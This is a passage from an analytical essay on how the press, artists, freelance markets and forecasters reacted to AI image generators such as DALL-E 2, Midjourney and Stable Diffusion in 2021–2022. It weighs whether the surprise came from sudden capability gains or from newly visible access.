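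Hyperallergic wrote that the winning picture would have been "impossible even five years ago" and that AI art had improved "exponentially in the last several years". Both statements allow for gradual progress, but Hyperallergic's examples all came from the previous 15 months or so: a set of Midjourney travel posters, an artist's generated sculptures, and a version of DALL-E that had gone viral. Neither Hyperallergic nor Roose mentions DALL-E 1's announcement or GLIDE, so their readers learned that the technology had a history but not about its largest measured improvement.

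The impression of suddenness came more from headlines and the people reporters quoted. One Twitter user wrote that everyone was "watching the death of artistry unfold right before our eyes". Roose and Hyperallergic both quoted the tweet, and its key phrase appears under the headline of Batycka's article for the art news site Artnet, *An A.I.-Generated Artwork Won First Prize at a Colorado State Fair*. The Conversation had earlier used the headline *AI art is everywhere right now*, which could describe a sudden invention or a sudden fashion equally well.

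Some reports also got the process wrong, in ways that would affect how sudden the change seemed. KETR told listeners that AI had created the picture "entirely" and that the program made images "with the click of a button". Someone who heard that would have credited the machine with Allen's 80 hours of choosing and correcting. Batycka called the work a digital collage and described Midjourney as a program for blending images. A reader who took that literally might have concluded that there was little new technology at all, since people have made collages for a long time. (A diffusion model doesn't paste existing pictures together.)

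Reporters had much less to write about in 2021, when OpenAI presented its systems mainly in research papers. A general newspaper could have covered DALL-E 1 or GLIDE as a science story, but the prize story had a winner willing to say outrageous things, angry artists, and a program that readers could try immediately. So even if reporters wrote far more about AI art in 2022 than in 2021, that doesn't mean the technology improved by a similar amount.

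### Counting articles

Studies that count words and articles can correct for a focus on memorable cases, but the larger ones centre on ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI released in November 2022. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) covers 5,846 news articles. The researchers kept the 49,120 sentences that mentioned AI, about eight per article, and ran them through a program that uses labels called frames to mark the kinds of situation or thing each sentence describes. In a sentence about ChatGPT writing research papers, for example, the program labels "papers" as "Text" and marks "research" as its genre. It produced 420,155 labels in all.

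"Physical artworks" was one of the four frames whose frequency changed most, in relative terms, between the two halves of the period. The researchers explain that AI images entered public discussion before AI text did. They note that DALL-E 2 and Midjourney both entered beta in July 2022, so coverage of images was already growing in the first half. This is evidence that the press had noticed image generators before ChatGPT made AI a constant topic.

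The researchers attribute the pattern to the July dates, but frame counts alone can't confirm this. The arguments in August or Stable Diffusion could have caused the same growth. *Landscape of Generative AI in Global News* (2024) is less informative about images. It analyses a large international collection of articles and finds that the amount of coverage after ChatGPT's launch varied over time and between places. The tone was mostly optimistic but more reserved about regulation and security.

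Article counts also overstate the number of independent signs of public interest, because outlets reuse the same material. Smithsonian magazine's report on the prize took its interviews with Allen and the judges from the *Pueblo Chieftain* and added quotations from *Vice*, *The Atlantic* and the *New York Times*. Several outlets repeated the same tweets. Ten articles about the prize might rest on two or three interviews.

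A fair comparison with 2021 would count the articles that named each system in the same outlets during the few weeks after its announcement, and would separate science and technology pages from general news. If DALL-E 1 received as many technology articles as DALL-E 2 but far fewer general ones, that would suggest that specialists had followed the progress and the wider public had not.

### What search data could settle

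Google Trends, which charts how often people search for a term, is a natural place to look for changes in attention. It doesn't report the number of searches, however. Google takes a sample, divides the searches for a term by all searches in the same place and period, and rescales the results so that the highest point on the chart is 100. Here is an example with invented numbers:

| | January 2021 | December 2021 | April 2022 | June 2022 |
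|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searches for the term, per million | 6 | 3 | 60 | 300 |
| Score on a chart of both years | 2 | 1 | 20 | 100 |
| Score on a chart of 2021 alone | 100 | 50 | | |

January 2021 is the peak of the shorter chart but looks like a time when nobody cared on the longer one. Both charts are correct, but someone who saw only one could easily draw the wrong conclusion. A score of 100 doesn't mean a term was widely searched, because every term charted alone reaches 100 at its own peak.

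The programs' names also make search data hard to interpret. "Glide" is an ordinary English word and "imagen" is Spanish for "image", so most searches for either have nothing to do with AI. Searches for "DALL-E" in June 2022 would include many from people looking for DALL-E mini. "Midjourney" is a much better search term because it has few other uses.

Some dates are better than others for testing what caused a rise in searches. In April 2022, people could see DALL-E 2's pictures but almost nobody could use the program, so a rise then would reflect the announcement and the pictures. On 28 September, OpenAI dropped the waiting list without introducing a new model, so a rise then would mostly reflect access. The best test for controversy is searches for "Midjourney" after 30 August. The tweet and the *New York Times* article appeared in the same week, so weekly figures would be too coarse,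 but daily figures could show which came before the rise.

### Announcement, access or argument

The events of 2022 suggest that attention to AI art had more than one trigger. DALL-E 2's pictures spread in the spring, while the program was still closed to nearly everyone, and DALL-E mini took off in June after an upgrade. The uproar over Allen's prize followed neither a release nor a technical advance. It is the clearest evidence that other things can trigger attention, but it mainly shows what makes a news story.

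Press coverage can also cause the attention that researchers later count. Someone who reads about the prize may search for Midjourney, make a few pictures and post them, which gives reporters more to write about. A chart of searches would then show a steep rise even if the programs had not changed.

When Allen applied for copyright on 21 September 2022, he did not mention AI on the form. The Copyright Office learned that he had used Midjourney after the picture drew national media attention, and an examiner asked him about his prompts only after that. The coverage also affected the fair. The Colorado State Fair's *2024 Fine Arts Competition Entry Form* (2024) had a yes-or-no column for work created with an AI generator. The digital category grew from 21 entries in 2022 to 55 in 2023, and some of the newcomers had probably read about Allen.

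## What the artists' protests responded to

Artists had several complaints about AI images in 2022, and only some depended on how good the images were. An illustrator could object to a company training a model on her paintings even if the model's pictures were terrible, but she would lose commissions to it only if clients would accept those pictures. We therefore have to consider each objection separately when using the protests as evidence of how suddenly the technology changed.

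### From the first bans to the lawsuit

Organized opposition began within weeks of the public getting good image generators. Stable Diffusion came out on 22 August 2022, and the row over the Colorado prize started eight days later. The main events after that were:

- By 16 September 2022: Newgrounds, a site for art, games and animation, bans AI-generated images.
- By 13 October: Getty Images, which sells stock photographs, bans them too.
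- Late October: Pixiv, a Japanese site for illustrators, starts requiring people to label AI images.
- December: artists fill the portfolio site ArtStation with copies of a "No to AI-generated images" placard.
- January 2023: the artists Sarah Andersen, Kelly McKernan and Karla Ortiz sue Stability AI, Midjourney and the art site DeviantArt over training on artists' work without permission.
- May 2023: Pixiv bans the use of AI to imitate a particular artist's style.

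These dates are closer to when the public gained access to the tools than to when people first saw pictures of the new quality. DALL-E 2's pictures had been widely shared on Twitter since April. Individual artists may well have complained about them then, but the bans and campaigns came only after anyone could make such pictures. At least one ban had a cause other than artists' anger. *AI can't get enough of this fantasy artist* (Rylah, 2022) reports that Getty acted out of fear of future copyright problems.

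### What each objection needed

Artists' own statements contain at least five separate objections. The table lists what had to be true before each one made sense.

| Objection | Public access | Quality of the pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Training without consent | Not needed, but artists had to find out | Any |
| Imitation of a named artist's style | Needed | A recognizable style, even with bad anatomy |
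| Lost work | Clients or competitors need it | Good enough for the job |
| Floods of images | Needed, and cheap | Good enough that people bother to post them |
| Undisclosed use | At least one user needs it | Good enough to pass as human work |

None of the five complaints depended on a sudden jump in capability. A jump could make the complaints come sooner or closer together, but an illustrator who loses a book cover commission to a machine loses the same work whether the machine improved suddenly or over ten years.

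### Training without consent

Companies were training on pictures from the web well before 2022, as OpenAI did for DALL-E 1 and GLIDE, but artists did not protest the practice in 2021. OpenAI didn't publish its training images, so artists who suspected their work was among them couldn't check.

Stable Diffusion was different because its training images came from LAION-5B, an open collection built by a German nonprofit. MIT Technology Review's *This artist is dominating AI-generated art. And he's not happy about it* (2022) describes how outsiders examined it. The technologist Andy Baio analyzed 12 million of the 600 million images used in training and found that a large share came from sites such as Pinterest and the art shop Fine Art America. The Berlin artists Holly Herndon and Mat Dryhurst built Have I Been Trained, a website where artists could search the collection's 5.8 billion images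 for their work. Ortiz found her own work in the data.

The artists' protests were close to a pure case of late discovery. They fit the visibility account, although they responded to newly visible training data rather than to better pictures.

The quality of the pictures may explain why so many artists cared. A program that learned from paintings to sort photographs would probably have upset fewer people. *Tracing Generative AI in Digital Art* (Meng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) quotes a professional painter who said that if AI could borrow from her drawings without asking, "it's stealing my future opportunities". She objected to the competition as well as the lack of consent, and a program that made useless pictures would not have competed with her.

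### Greg Rutkowski's name

Greg Rutkowski is a Polish artist who paints dragons, wizards and castles for games such as *Dungeons & Dragons*. In mid-September 2022, less than four weeks after Stable Diffusion's release, his name appeared in about 93,000 prompts on Lexica, a site that had collected more than 10 million of the model's images and prompts. Michelangelo, Picasso and Leonardo da Vinci each appeared in about 2,000 prompts or fewer. When Rylah searched the site for "cat" in October, she got 16,800 results.

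This was partly luck. Disco Diffusion, an earlier image generator, used Rutkowski's name as an example prompt, and some users may have kept using it. He had also posted many high-quality pictures online with English descriptions, which he added for people who use screen readers. The descriptions made the pictures easy to collect, and the model could learn from them what each picture showed.

Rutkowski told MIT Technology Review that he had at first thought the prompts might bring him new audiences. Then he searched for his name to see whether a piece had been published and found pictures with his name attached that weren't his. After only a month of this, he was worried about the next year and said, "I probably won't be able to find my work out there."

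An imitation could prompt this objection even if its quality was much lower than an art director would demand. The magazine's own attempts with Stable Diffusion included a wizard with hair but no head, and another wizard facing a one-winged dragon. They still looked somewhat like Rutkowski's work, because his style depends largely on light, colour and composition.

Access to the models mattered more. Harrison Dupré reports in *Guy Puts Artist Back Into AI System* that Rutkowski and other artists asked Stability AI to remove their work from its models, and that someone then made an image generator for Rutkowski's style. Open weights make this hard to prevent, since anyone with the right hardware can train a copy further on a chosen artist's pictures. OpenAI could at least block an artist's name in its own program.

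By 2023, Rutkowski was saying that copies were making his originals hard to find and harming his career, according to PC Gamer's *Popular fantasy artist claims AI has ripped him off more than Picasso*. A count of prompts can't confirm his account, since most people who typed his name were never going to commission a painting from him.

### Floods and undisclosed pictures

Peak weekly uploads to Pixiv rose by more than 50%, from roughly 130,000 new artworks around October 2022 to 200,000 by May 2023, according to Wei (2024) in *Understanding the Impact of AI Generated Content on Social Media*. The study collected 15.2 million artworks uploaded between January 2022 and early January 2024, about 2.5 million of which were labeled as AI-generated.

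Views and comments did not rise to match. In 2023, AI pictures received about 20% of the views and 12% of the comments. If the totals stayed flat, those views and comments would otherwise have gone to human artists. So an artist could lose part of her audience to AI pictures that people found less interesting individually, because there were so many of them.

Wei also reports that 4.3% fewer new creators of human-made art joined after AI images arrived. The number fell from 69,326 in the first months of 2022 to 66,463 in the same months of 2023, which is a drop of 4.1%. (Dividing by the later number gives 4.3%.) Without a similar site that stayed free of AI pictures to compare against, it's hard to attribute such a small change to AI. Creators who had been on Pixiv for years remained as active as before, at least until May 2023, when some left in protest at what they saw as abuse of AI. That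 month, Pixiv introduced its ban on imitating artists' styles and barred AI images from Fanbox, a subscription service through which many of its artists earn money.

The growth on Pixiv took about seven months, although Stable Diffusion had been free since August. Most pictures on the site are in anime styles, and NovelAI, which had trained its own version of Stable Diffusion on anime, launched an image service in October. AI images may have become passable later for Pixiv's users than for people who wanted fantasy landscapes.

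Art communities on Reddit saw much less AI art. In *Examining the Prevalence and Dynamics of AI-Generated Media in Art Subreddits*, Matatov, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2024) studied 57 of these communities (subreddits), 24 of which banned AI images. They searched for posts in which the poster or a commenter said that a picture was AI-generated. They used a language model to classify the texts, and its labels matched human labels 82% to 93% of the time on test samples. In 2022 and 2023, such posts made up only 0.49% of all image posts.

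That figure leaves out AI pictures that nobody admitted or noticed, so the true share was probably higher. Even so, half a percent is a small share. Either people felt overrun because of what they saw on other sites, or a small number of pictures was enough to annoy them. One account alone made 602 openly labelled AI posts between mid-January and early May 2022.

Posts whose creators acknowledged using AI peaked in August 2022 and then declined. Accusations of AI use also rose sharply that month but lasted longer, staying high until January 2023. In 87% of the posts that drew an accusation, the commenter was the first to mention AI. Matatov and colleagues didn't check whether the accusations were true, and some of the accused had surely painted their pictures by hand.

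This kind of suspicion arises only when AI images can pass for human work and good image generators are widely available. In 2021, a commenter had little reason to think that a stranger had access to one. In subreddits with no rule about AI, the share of accusations with a negative tone rose from 28% in early 2023 to 51% at the end of the year.

A hobbyist in the study by Meng and colleagues said her name used to guarantee originality, and asked what her signature meant if people couldn't tell the difference. The economist Christos Makridis makes the related point in *Creative Work in the Age of Generative AI* (2026) that reliable proof of who made a picture is worth money if audiences value human-made work.

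### Seventeen painters in China

Meng and colleagues asked a group of Chinese digital painters the same questions every year from 2021 to 2025, so we can track their objections as AI pictures improved. The group started with 17 painters, 11 of them professionals, and had 15 in 2022 and 13 in 2024. Each year the painters rated a list of statements from 0 to 10 and gave an interview.

In the 2021 interviews, many painters were mildly curious about AI. One recalled that it "felt like a toy, not something that could threaten me". A year later, painters were calling the pictures garbage and visual gibberish. Their attitude scores changed less than their language. The average score for using AI in creative work was already low in 2021, at 2.18, and fell to 1.20 in 2022 before rising steeply.

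| Average rating, 0 to 10 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive attitude to AI in creative work | 1.20 | 5.07 | 8.07 |
| AI can reproduce some artistic style or expression | 0.33 | 2.73 | 6.43 |
| AI may make artworks too similar | 7.40 | 5.13 | 2.57 |
| Copyright and authorship need clarifying | 8.40 | 9.07 | 9.57 |

The painters were most hostile when they thought the pictures were worst. This fits poorly with a simple version of the threshold account, in which artists start to protest once the machine can do their job. In 2022 they complained largely that bad pictures were everywhere. They had hardly used the tools themselves (the average for frequent use was 1.33), so they were reacting mainly to what other people posted, as the visibility account predicts.

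Still, people often disparage competitors they fear. The same painters became more worried in 2022 that AI would reduce demand for artists' work, and that worry would make little sense if they thought nobody could ever want AI-generated pictures. Clients may also have been easier to please than painters.

Concern about copyright was already 7.82 in 2021, when only one of the 17 painters had used AI in their work, and it kept rising while the painters warmed to the technology. So this objection didn't come from disliking the pictures, and it persisted as the pictures improved. But the question was about the ownership of AI works in general, so it only partly measures anger about training.

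Seventeen people are too few to represent a profession, and the four who dropped out may have been among the more hostile. Meng and colleagues also did not separate the effect of better software from that of pressure from colleagues and clients, which several painters mentioned. The record is also inconsistent, since one of the 2025 quotations is attributed to a painter whom the participant table lists as leaving after 2022.

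The warmer scores did not disprove the fear of lost income. By 2025, five painters had reported lower pay, fewer jobs or unemployment. One had gone from producing one game concept drawing a week to producing three a day, for almost the same salary.

### Counting lost commissions

Software could do some design work years before 2022. *Can There be Art Without an Artist?*, a paper from September 2022, gives the example of Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, which was already generating product advertisements in bulk in 2018. A banner with a shoe on a plain background needs much less skill than a fantasy painting, so some jobs were at risk long before others.

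In the largest study of what happened to freelancers, *Who is AI replacing?*, Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2025) found that job posts for image creation fell by 17% after the new generators came out. They used about 1.2 million posts from a large international freelancing site, covering July 2021 to July 2023. Because demand was falling across the site, they compared graphic design and 3D modelling with data entry, audio work and video work, which they considered harder to automate. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes any change that both groups share, and they attributed the remaining change to AI.

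The averages in the 2024 working paper by Demirci and colleagues are enough to check the result. They give the logarithm of the number of posts before and after 20 July 2022:

image jobs: (−0.36 − 0.32) ÷ 2 = −0.34

comparison jobs: (−0.25 − 0.07 − 0.14) ÷ 3 = −0.153

difference: −0.34 + 0.153 = −0.187

Converted back from logarithms, −0.187 is a relative fall of 17% (e^−0.187 is 0.83), so the published figure is right. Image jobs fell by about 29% in all, and the comparison jobs fell by about 14%. The relative fall depends heavily on the choice of comparison. It would be about 9% against data entry alone and about 24% against audio work alone.

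The 17% fall also covers eight months after the release of ChatGPT. When the researchers ended the comparison at the release, the fall was 13%. Three other statistical methods gave falls of roughly 11%, 8% and 6% for this shorter period, and the 6% fall was not clearly different from zero.

The result for 3D modelling is a little suspicious because posts fell by about 16%, nearly as much as the 18% for graphic design, even though the image generators of 2022 made flat pictures rather than 3D models. Some clients may have wanted only a picture of an object and no longer needed anyone to model it. But one of the four alternative methods showed no clear fall in 3D modelling, while all four showed one in graphic design. The evidence for a fall in graphic design is therefore stronger than the combined figure suggests.

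*The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (Hui, Reshef and Zhou, 2024) reports what looks like a much smaller number. It covers about 81,000 freelancers on Upwork, another large site, from January 2022 to April 2023. After April 2022, those who offered design, image editing and art had 2.1% fewer jobs a month and earned 5.2% less than freelancers in less affected occupations.

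These figures probably understate the loss. The same paper reports that writers also got about 2% fewer jobs because of ChatGPT. But a writer's chance of getting any job in a given month fell by about 10%, and those who did get work had nearly 5% fewer jobs, which makes a combined fall of around 14%. The 2% comes from a mathematical transformation that can handle months with no jobs, but its results can't be read as ordinary percentages when most months have none. The image freelancers' 2.1% comes from the same transformation, so their real loss may have been several times larger, and perhaps close to the figure Demirci and colleagues found.

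Hui and colleagues could see only freelancers who still had active profiles in April 2023, so their data leave out anyone who had already left. They also couldn't tell whether clients were offering less work or more freelancers were competing for it. Skill didn't seem to protect image freelancers, since those with higher past earnings lost more, if anything.

### Why release dates can't separate access from quality

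The two freelance studies use different starting dates. Hui and colleagues start in April 2022, when OpenAI unveiled DALL-E 2, though almost no client could use it for the next three months. Demirci and colleagues start on 20 July, when OpenAI began inviting a million people to use DALL-E 2, eight days after Midjourney opened to everyone.

Demirci and colleagues found no clear gap between image jobs and the other jobs before July. Until April, anyone could use weak tools such as VQGAN-CLIP, and from April to July, clients could also see excellent pictures from DALL-E 2 but couldn't make them. Clients kept hiring designers in both periods. The test could have missed a small effect, but it seems that neither free access to weak tools nor seeing pictures from a good one took much work away from designers.

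In July and August, clients got access to AI art programs and better image quality at the same time. Demand for designers fell afterwards, but we can't tell from the timing how much each change contributed. If clients will replace a designer only with a program that is both available and good enough, it may not make sense to separate the two contributions.

A theft in October 2022 changed access to image generators and little else. NovelAI launched its anime generator on 3 October, and on 6 October hackers leaked the model, so anyone could run it for free. Zhang, Yuan and Xiong (2023), in *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium*, argue that Chinese customers could hardly use image generators before the leak because of policy, language and payment barriers. They studied 197,068 orders on Mihuashi, a Chinese site for commissioning art, and compared full-length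 drawings of anime characters with wallpapers, which they thought the leaked model was unlikely to draw well.

Prices for the character drawings reportedly fell by 64%, while orders rose by 121% and revenue rose by 56%. These figures can't all be right, because 36% of the old price times 221% of the old orders would give only 80% of the old revenue. The error came from reading changes in logarithms as percentages. Correct conversion gives a fall of about 47% in prices, a rise of about 235% in orders, and a rise of about 76% in revenue, which are consistent (0.526 × 3.353 = 1.76).

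The best models didn't improve in those three days, so the leak is good evidence that access can change a market without a technical advance. The leaked model was a good one, though, so quality may still have mattered. The study also compares character drawings with only one other category, so anything else that happened to character drawings that autumn would look like an effect of AI. Its margins of error are practically zero only because the method can't estimate them from two categories.

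The effect also differed from what artists had feared. There was more work, and artists who had registered before the leak won 97% of the orders. Much of the growth came from people ordering cheap pictures for personal use, which lowered the average price. Prices for commercial work fell much less. At the new average price, an artist would still need almost two commissions to earn as much as one used to pay.

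Goldberg (2026), in *Generative AI & Creative Goods*, instead uses a rule change at a large marketplace for stock images, which announced in December 2022 that artists could sell labelled AI pictures in some markets but not others. Everyone had access to the same generators, so differences between the permitted and prohibited markets should reflect the rules rather than the quality of the software. This better measures the effect of AI pictures entering a market, but it can't show whether worse pictures would have had the same effect.

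The loss of work on freelancing sites may not extend to artists in general. Makridis (2025), in *The Labor Market Effect of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Artists*, drew partly on Gallup surveys of American workers from 2023 to 2025 and found that artists used AI mostly for ideas and supporting tasks. He concluded that the evidence suggests a change in artists' tasks more than immediate harm to their employment. Both findings could be right, because freelancers who make logos for strangers are easier to replace than salaried art directors.

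### Artists who welcomed the tools

The New York Times' *AI-Generated Art Won a Prize. Artists Aren't Happy* (2022) reports that some artists defended Jason Allen's prize by comparing AI with Photoshop. Allen's critics could accept part of this comparison. One wrote that she could see how AI art might be useful, but not how generating a picture made someone an artist. Her objection would apply however good the picture was.

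Some people used AI tools and also resented them. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026) reports interviews with 30 Bangladeshi freelancers. Ten of the 11 who worked in design and media used AI, seven said it was replacing work, and six were in both groups. One designer said that a logo used to take three to five days and that AI could now make it in 15 minutes at most. This saves designers time, but they lose income once clients find out and stop paying for days of work.

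The Chinese painters describe the same pressure. One said in 2024 that he disliked AI art but had no choice, because his colleagues were already using it. So artists' use of AI is poor evidence that they had dropped their objections.

### Whether late objections are weaker objections

Even if artists were partly reacting to things that had been going on for years, that doesn't mean the backlash was a misunderstanding. Suppose an illustrator learns in September 2022 that a company copied her portfolio in 2021. She is surprised because she hadn't known, but the company did copy her work, and she can reasonably object to that.

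The visibility account explains when people became angry, but whether they were right depends on the objection. The claim that artists lost work is partly factual, so freelance data can support or undermine it, while the objection about consent is mostly about rights. Gill Dennis, a lawyer at the firm Pinsent Masons, told MIT Technology Review that training a model on scraped images without the artist's consent could infringe copyright in Britain, where Stability AI is based. A court could decide that question without knowing whether image quality had followed its earlier trend.

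Most artists had no way of knowing that developers were training models on their work, so their earlier silence doesn't show that they accepted it. Those who found out had no reliable way to refuse. Carolyn Henderson, who manages the work of her husband, the painter Steve Henderson, emailed Stability AI asking it to remove his pictures. She said the request was "neither acknowledged nor answered".

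## Whether people who followed the research were also surprised

People who read the GLIDE paper in December 2021 were well informed when DALL-E 2 appeared four months later. If they expected the pictures of 2022, the public was startled mainly because it had missed the earlier work. If they were startled too, missing that work doesn't fully explain the public's reaction. It also matters what surprised them, because an expert can be sure that good pictures are coming but misjudge the date, or get the date right but not foresee that millions of people will want to make them.

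What people wrote beforehand is better evidence than what they remember, because people can easily feel afterwards that they saw something coming. No surviving forecast from before 2022 seems to give a date for text-to-image models reaching a stated quality. The written record consists of forecasts on related subjects and reactions to DALL-E 1 and GLIDE when they came out.

### Forecasts on neighbouring subjects

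Fortune (2023) presents a 2014 remark by Sam Altman as a failed prediction. Altman, then head of the start-up fund Y Combinator, was talking at a conference about AI replacing workers. He said a computer doctor would be better at crunching numbers, but no existing system came close to handling cases that called for empathy, creativity or judgment. Fortune cites DALL-E as proof that this now sounds quaint. But Altman was describing 2014, when his statement was true of pictures, and he didn't say how long it would stay true.

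Altman's post about DALL-E 2 in April 2022 is more useful. As The Decoder reported, he wrote that a decade earlier people had expected AI to affect physical work first, then cognitive work, and "maybe someday" creative work, and that the order now looked likely to be reversed. The 2014 remark makes this recollection credible, at least for Altman's own expectations. But the post describes what people expected before any of the modern systems existed, so it doesn't show what someone who knew DALL-E 1 expected next.

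Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, came closer. In *Ilya Sutskever*, a short article looking ahead to 2021, he predicted that language models would "start to become aware of the visual world" that year. OpenAI announced DALL-E 1 and CLIP in the first week of January, so he was presumably describing work his colleagues had nearly finished. This fits the visibility account, in which insiders see progress first, but he didn't say how good the pictures would be.

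Surveys and forecasting contests mostly covered machines that recognize things. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checks a 2016 survey in which AI experts estimated when machines would reach milestones. Two of these were sorting previously unknown objects into classes and recognizing an object after seeing a single labelled picture of it. The median expert expected the first by mid-2020, and the article dates it to 2021, so the experts were only slightly too optimistic about it.

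In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned the forecasting site Metaculus to run a tournament on AI progress, with prize money. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) analysed the 69 of 111 questions that had clear answers by June 2023. None was about how well machines would generate pictures. The two closest were about how many papers would appear on multimodal learning, which covers models that combine text and images. Forecasters did well on both, with median predictions of 108 and 259 papers against actual counts of 109 and 248.

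Even after OpenAI announced DALL-E 1, forecasters were asked about image recognition rather than image generation. Metaculus opened *What will the value of the herein defined Image Classification Performance Index* (2021) on 14 February 2021, about six weeks after the announcement, to forecast how well programs would classify photographs two years later. The 33 forecasters expected an index of 131 and the result was 128.94, so they slightly overestimated progress in recognition.

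That question was an exception. Prieto found that forecasters generally underestimated progress on benchmarks, while they overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of papers. The result beat the median forecast on 15 of 19 resolved questions about computer vision, though the 19 are far from independent, since several concern the same benchmark at different dates. The same forecasters would probably have been too cautious about image generation as well, but that is a guess.

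Prieto suggests that AI does surprisingly well on benchmarks while attention and practical effects lag behind, which is close to the visibility account. He has doubts about this, because some of the other measures have little to do with AI and most of the forecasts came due before ChatGPT or very soon after it. Not all informed forecasters were too cautious. An earlier Metaculus series, which drew top forecasters and AI safety experts in late 2019 and early 2020, showed no bias in either direction on its 34 resolved questions.

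A careful reader of the literature might have predicted scores by extending the past trend in FID, which fell by 15.5% a year from 2017 to 2020. At that rate, DALL-E 1's score of about 28 would have fallen to about 22 by May 2022, but Imagen scored 7.27. A forecaster who relied on the trend would have been badly wrong, though a sensible one might not have trusted it because of the faults described earlier.

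### Reactions at each release

Specialists were first surprised in January 2021, when OpenAI announced DALL-E 1. Willison (2021), in *5th January 2021*, written the day of the announcement, called the examples "astonishing" and noted that a request for a baby daikon radish in a tutu walking a dog produced exactly that. *Tell Me a Picture*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, praised the "startling variety of prompts" the model could handle but pointed out that some of its pentagonal clocks had six or seven sides. It also traced the idea to a 2016 paper on generating images from text.

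People who had followed the research had less left to be surprised by in 2022 than people who first encountered AI art through DALL-E 2. This supports the visibility account. However, the AI researcher Matt White told VentureBeat that OpenAI had promoted the first DALL-E to the general public as well as to researchers, so many people who missed it could have seen it.

GLIDE's reception was more mixed than its measured improvement would suggest. *OpenAI Releases GLIDE* (He, 2021), published on Christmas Eve, described it as a scaled-down model that "rivals" DALL-E, although human judges had preferred GLIDE's pictures to DALL-E's for realism 87% of the time. The Decoder wrote that AI images were becoming more believable. *Catching Up with Generative Computer Vision in the New Year* (Pease, 2022), an analyst's note from January, called GLIDE an "exciting but easy-to-miss development". A forum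 post, *Photorealistic Image Synthesis from Text Prompts*, was much more enthusiastic and called GLIDE one of the most spectacular things the poster had seen in quite a while.

Even among people who knew about GLIDE, some saw a leap and others saw an efficient new version of DALL-E. They had only the paper's chosen samples and a weak public model to go on, which must have made it harder to judge how big the advance was.

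The main clue was public by May 2021, when OpenAI's diffusion models first beat adversarial networks on image quality, according to The Decoder's report on GLIDE. DALL-E 1 had already shown that a model could follow free-form prompts. GLIDE combined these two advances, and anyone reading OpenAI's papers could have thought of doing so. Yet Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face later said that most people in the area had not seen diffusion coming. If she was right, many experts had the information but didn't draw the conclusion, so secrecy can't explain their surprise.

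Informed people who tried DALL-E 2 were impressed, though some had hoped for more. The World Economic Forum's *Give this AI a few words of description* (2022) is by a writer who knew the strange-looking art that people had been making with neural networks for years. He and some friends asked for cats in the odd helmets of the band Devo, and he thought nearly all of the ten results could pass for professional photographs or drawings. *What DALL-E 2 can and cannot do*, an early tester's report, is full of delight at the surreal pictures. But the tester had wanted to illustrate fiction and was "somewhat disappointed" by how badly the model handled complex scenes.

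### What surprised the makers of DALL-E

Lack of access to OpenAI's work can't explain any surprise among its own staff. According to VentureBeat, Alex Nichol and Prafulla Dhariwal, who would help create DALL-E 2, were already working on diffusion models when the first DALL-E paper came out. The team was still startled by how much the pictures improved with guidance. That is the best evidence of expert surprise at the models' ability, but it dates from GLIDE's development in 2021, so it can't be a reaction to the systems that the public saw in 2022.

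Ramesh also told VentureBeat he was surprised that people were already finding DALL-E 2 useful. This surprise is partly about the model and partly about what people wanted from it, since a picture can help an artist try out ideas without meeting any particular technical standard.

Altman's remarks about DALL-E 2, in Will Douglas Heaven's MIT Technology Review article of 16 December 2022, separate ability from popularity better than Ramesh's do. Altman recalled that the staff had seen at once that they had a product. Heaven then writes, in his own words, that neither Altman nor the DALL-E team could have predicted how big a splash it would make. Altman commented that the technology had caught on with ordinary people, without saying what he had expected.

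If Heaven's summary is accurate, OpenAI knew it had something good but underestimated the public's response. The threshold account predicts roughly that, and so does the visibility account, since people who had watched the pictures improve for a year could easily forget how the pictures would look to someone who hadn't.

All of these are recollections, and Ramesh was speaking nine months after the launch. By then DALL-E 2 was a known success, and it is appealing to say that your own work turned out far better than you expected. Hindsight can also make people think they predicted a success more clearly than they did. Jeff Clune recalled predicting in 2016 that within a few years AI would produce any image people could describe, such as Donald Trump smirking as he took a bribe from Putin. If he remembers correctly, he made an early and accurate prediction. But "a few years" is vague, and he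 told the story after the prediction had come true.

Reporters writing an anniversary article also look for somebody who saw the change coming and somebody who was amazed by it, so they are unlikely to quote a researcher who expected modest progress and saw slightly more. Headlines can make uncertainty sound like surprise. The headline of The Conversation's article about AI art added that even experts didn't know what it would mean. The article, by a researcher of creative work with AI, is about uncertain consequences for artists and society. The researcher calls DALL-E 2 a major breakthrough but dates the start of the revolution to GPT-3, in June 2020.

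### Scott Alexander's bet

In June 2022 Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, made a bet that recorded what some informed people expected. DALL-E 2 was bad at compositionality, meaning that it often drew the right pieces but combined them wrongly. When asked for a red sphere on a blue cube with a yellow pyramid to the right, it drew shapes and colours in the wrong arrangement. Alexander guessed that a slightly better language model would fix most of this, probably within "a few months of future research". A commenter called Vitor thought the problem might be "AI-complete", or about as hard as building a machine with full human intelligence.

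Alexander explained his reasoning in Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet*. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had published lists of simple questions that OpenAI's language models got wrong. Alexander gave a later version of GPT-3 nine questions that GPT-2 had got wrong, and it got between five and seven right. He then gave it six that the original GPT-3 had got wrong, and scored it at 4.5. He expected image models to improve in the same way, and a bigger but otherwise similar DALL-E 3 to solve the problem in a year or two.

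They bet $100 on five scenes:

- in stained glass, a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth;
- in oils, a man in a factory looking at a cat in a top hat;
- as digital art, a child crossing a desert on a llama with a bell on its tail;
- as a 3D render, an astronaut in space holding a fox that is wearing lipstick;
- in pixel art, a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball.

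On 1 June 2025, the best available model would get ten attempts at each scene. Alexander would win if, for at least three scenes, at least one attempt was right in every detail. The pseudonymous writer Gwern would settle any disagreement.

The rule required the details to be correct, but it allowed ten tries at each scene, which left a lot of room for luck. A model that drew each scene correctly only once in 15 attempts would have about an even chance of getting a given scene right in ten tries, and so about an even chance of winning the bet.

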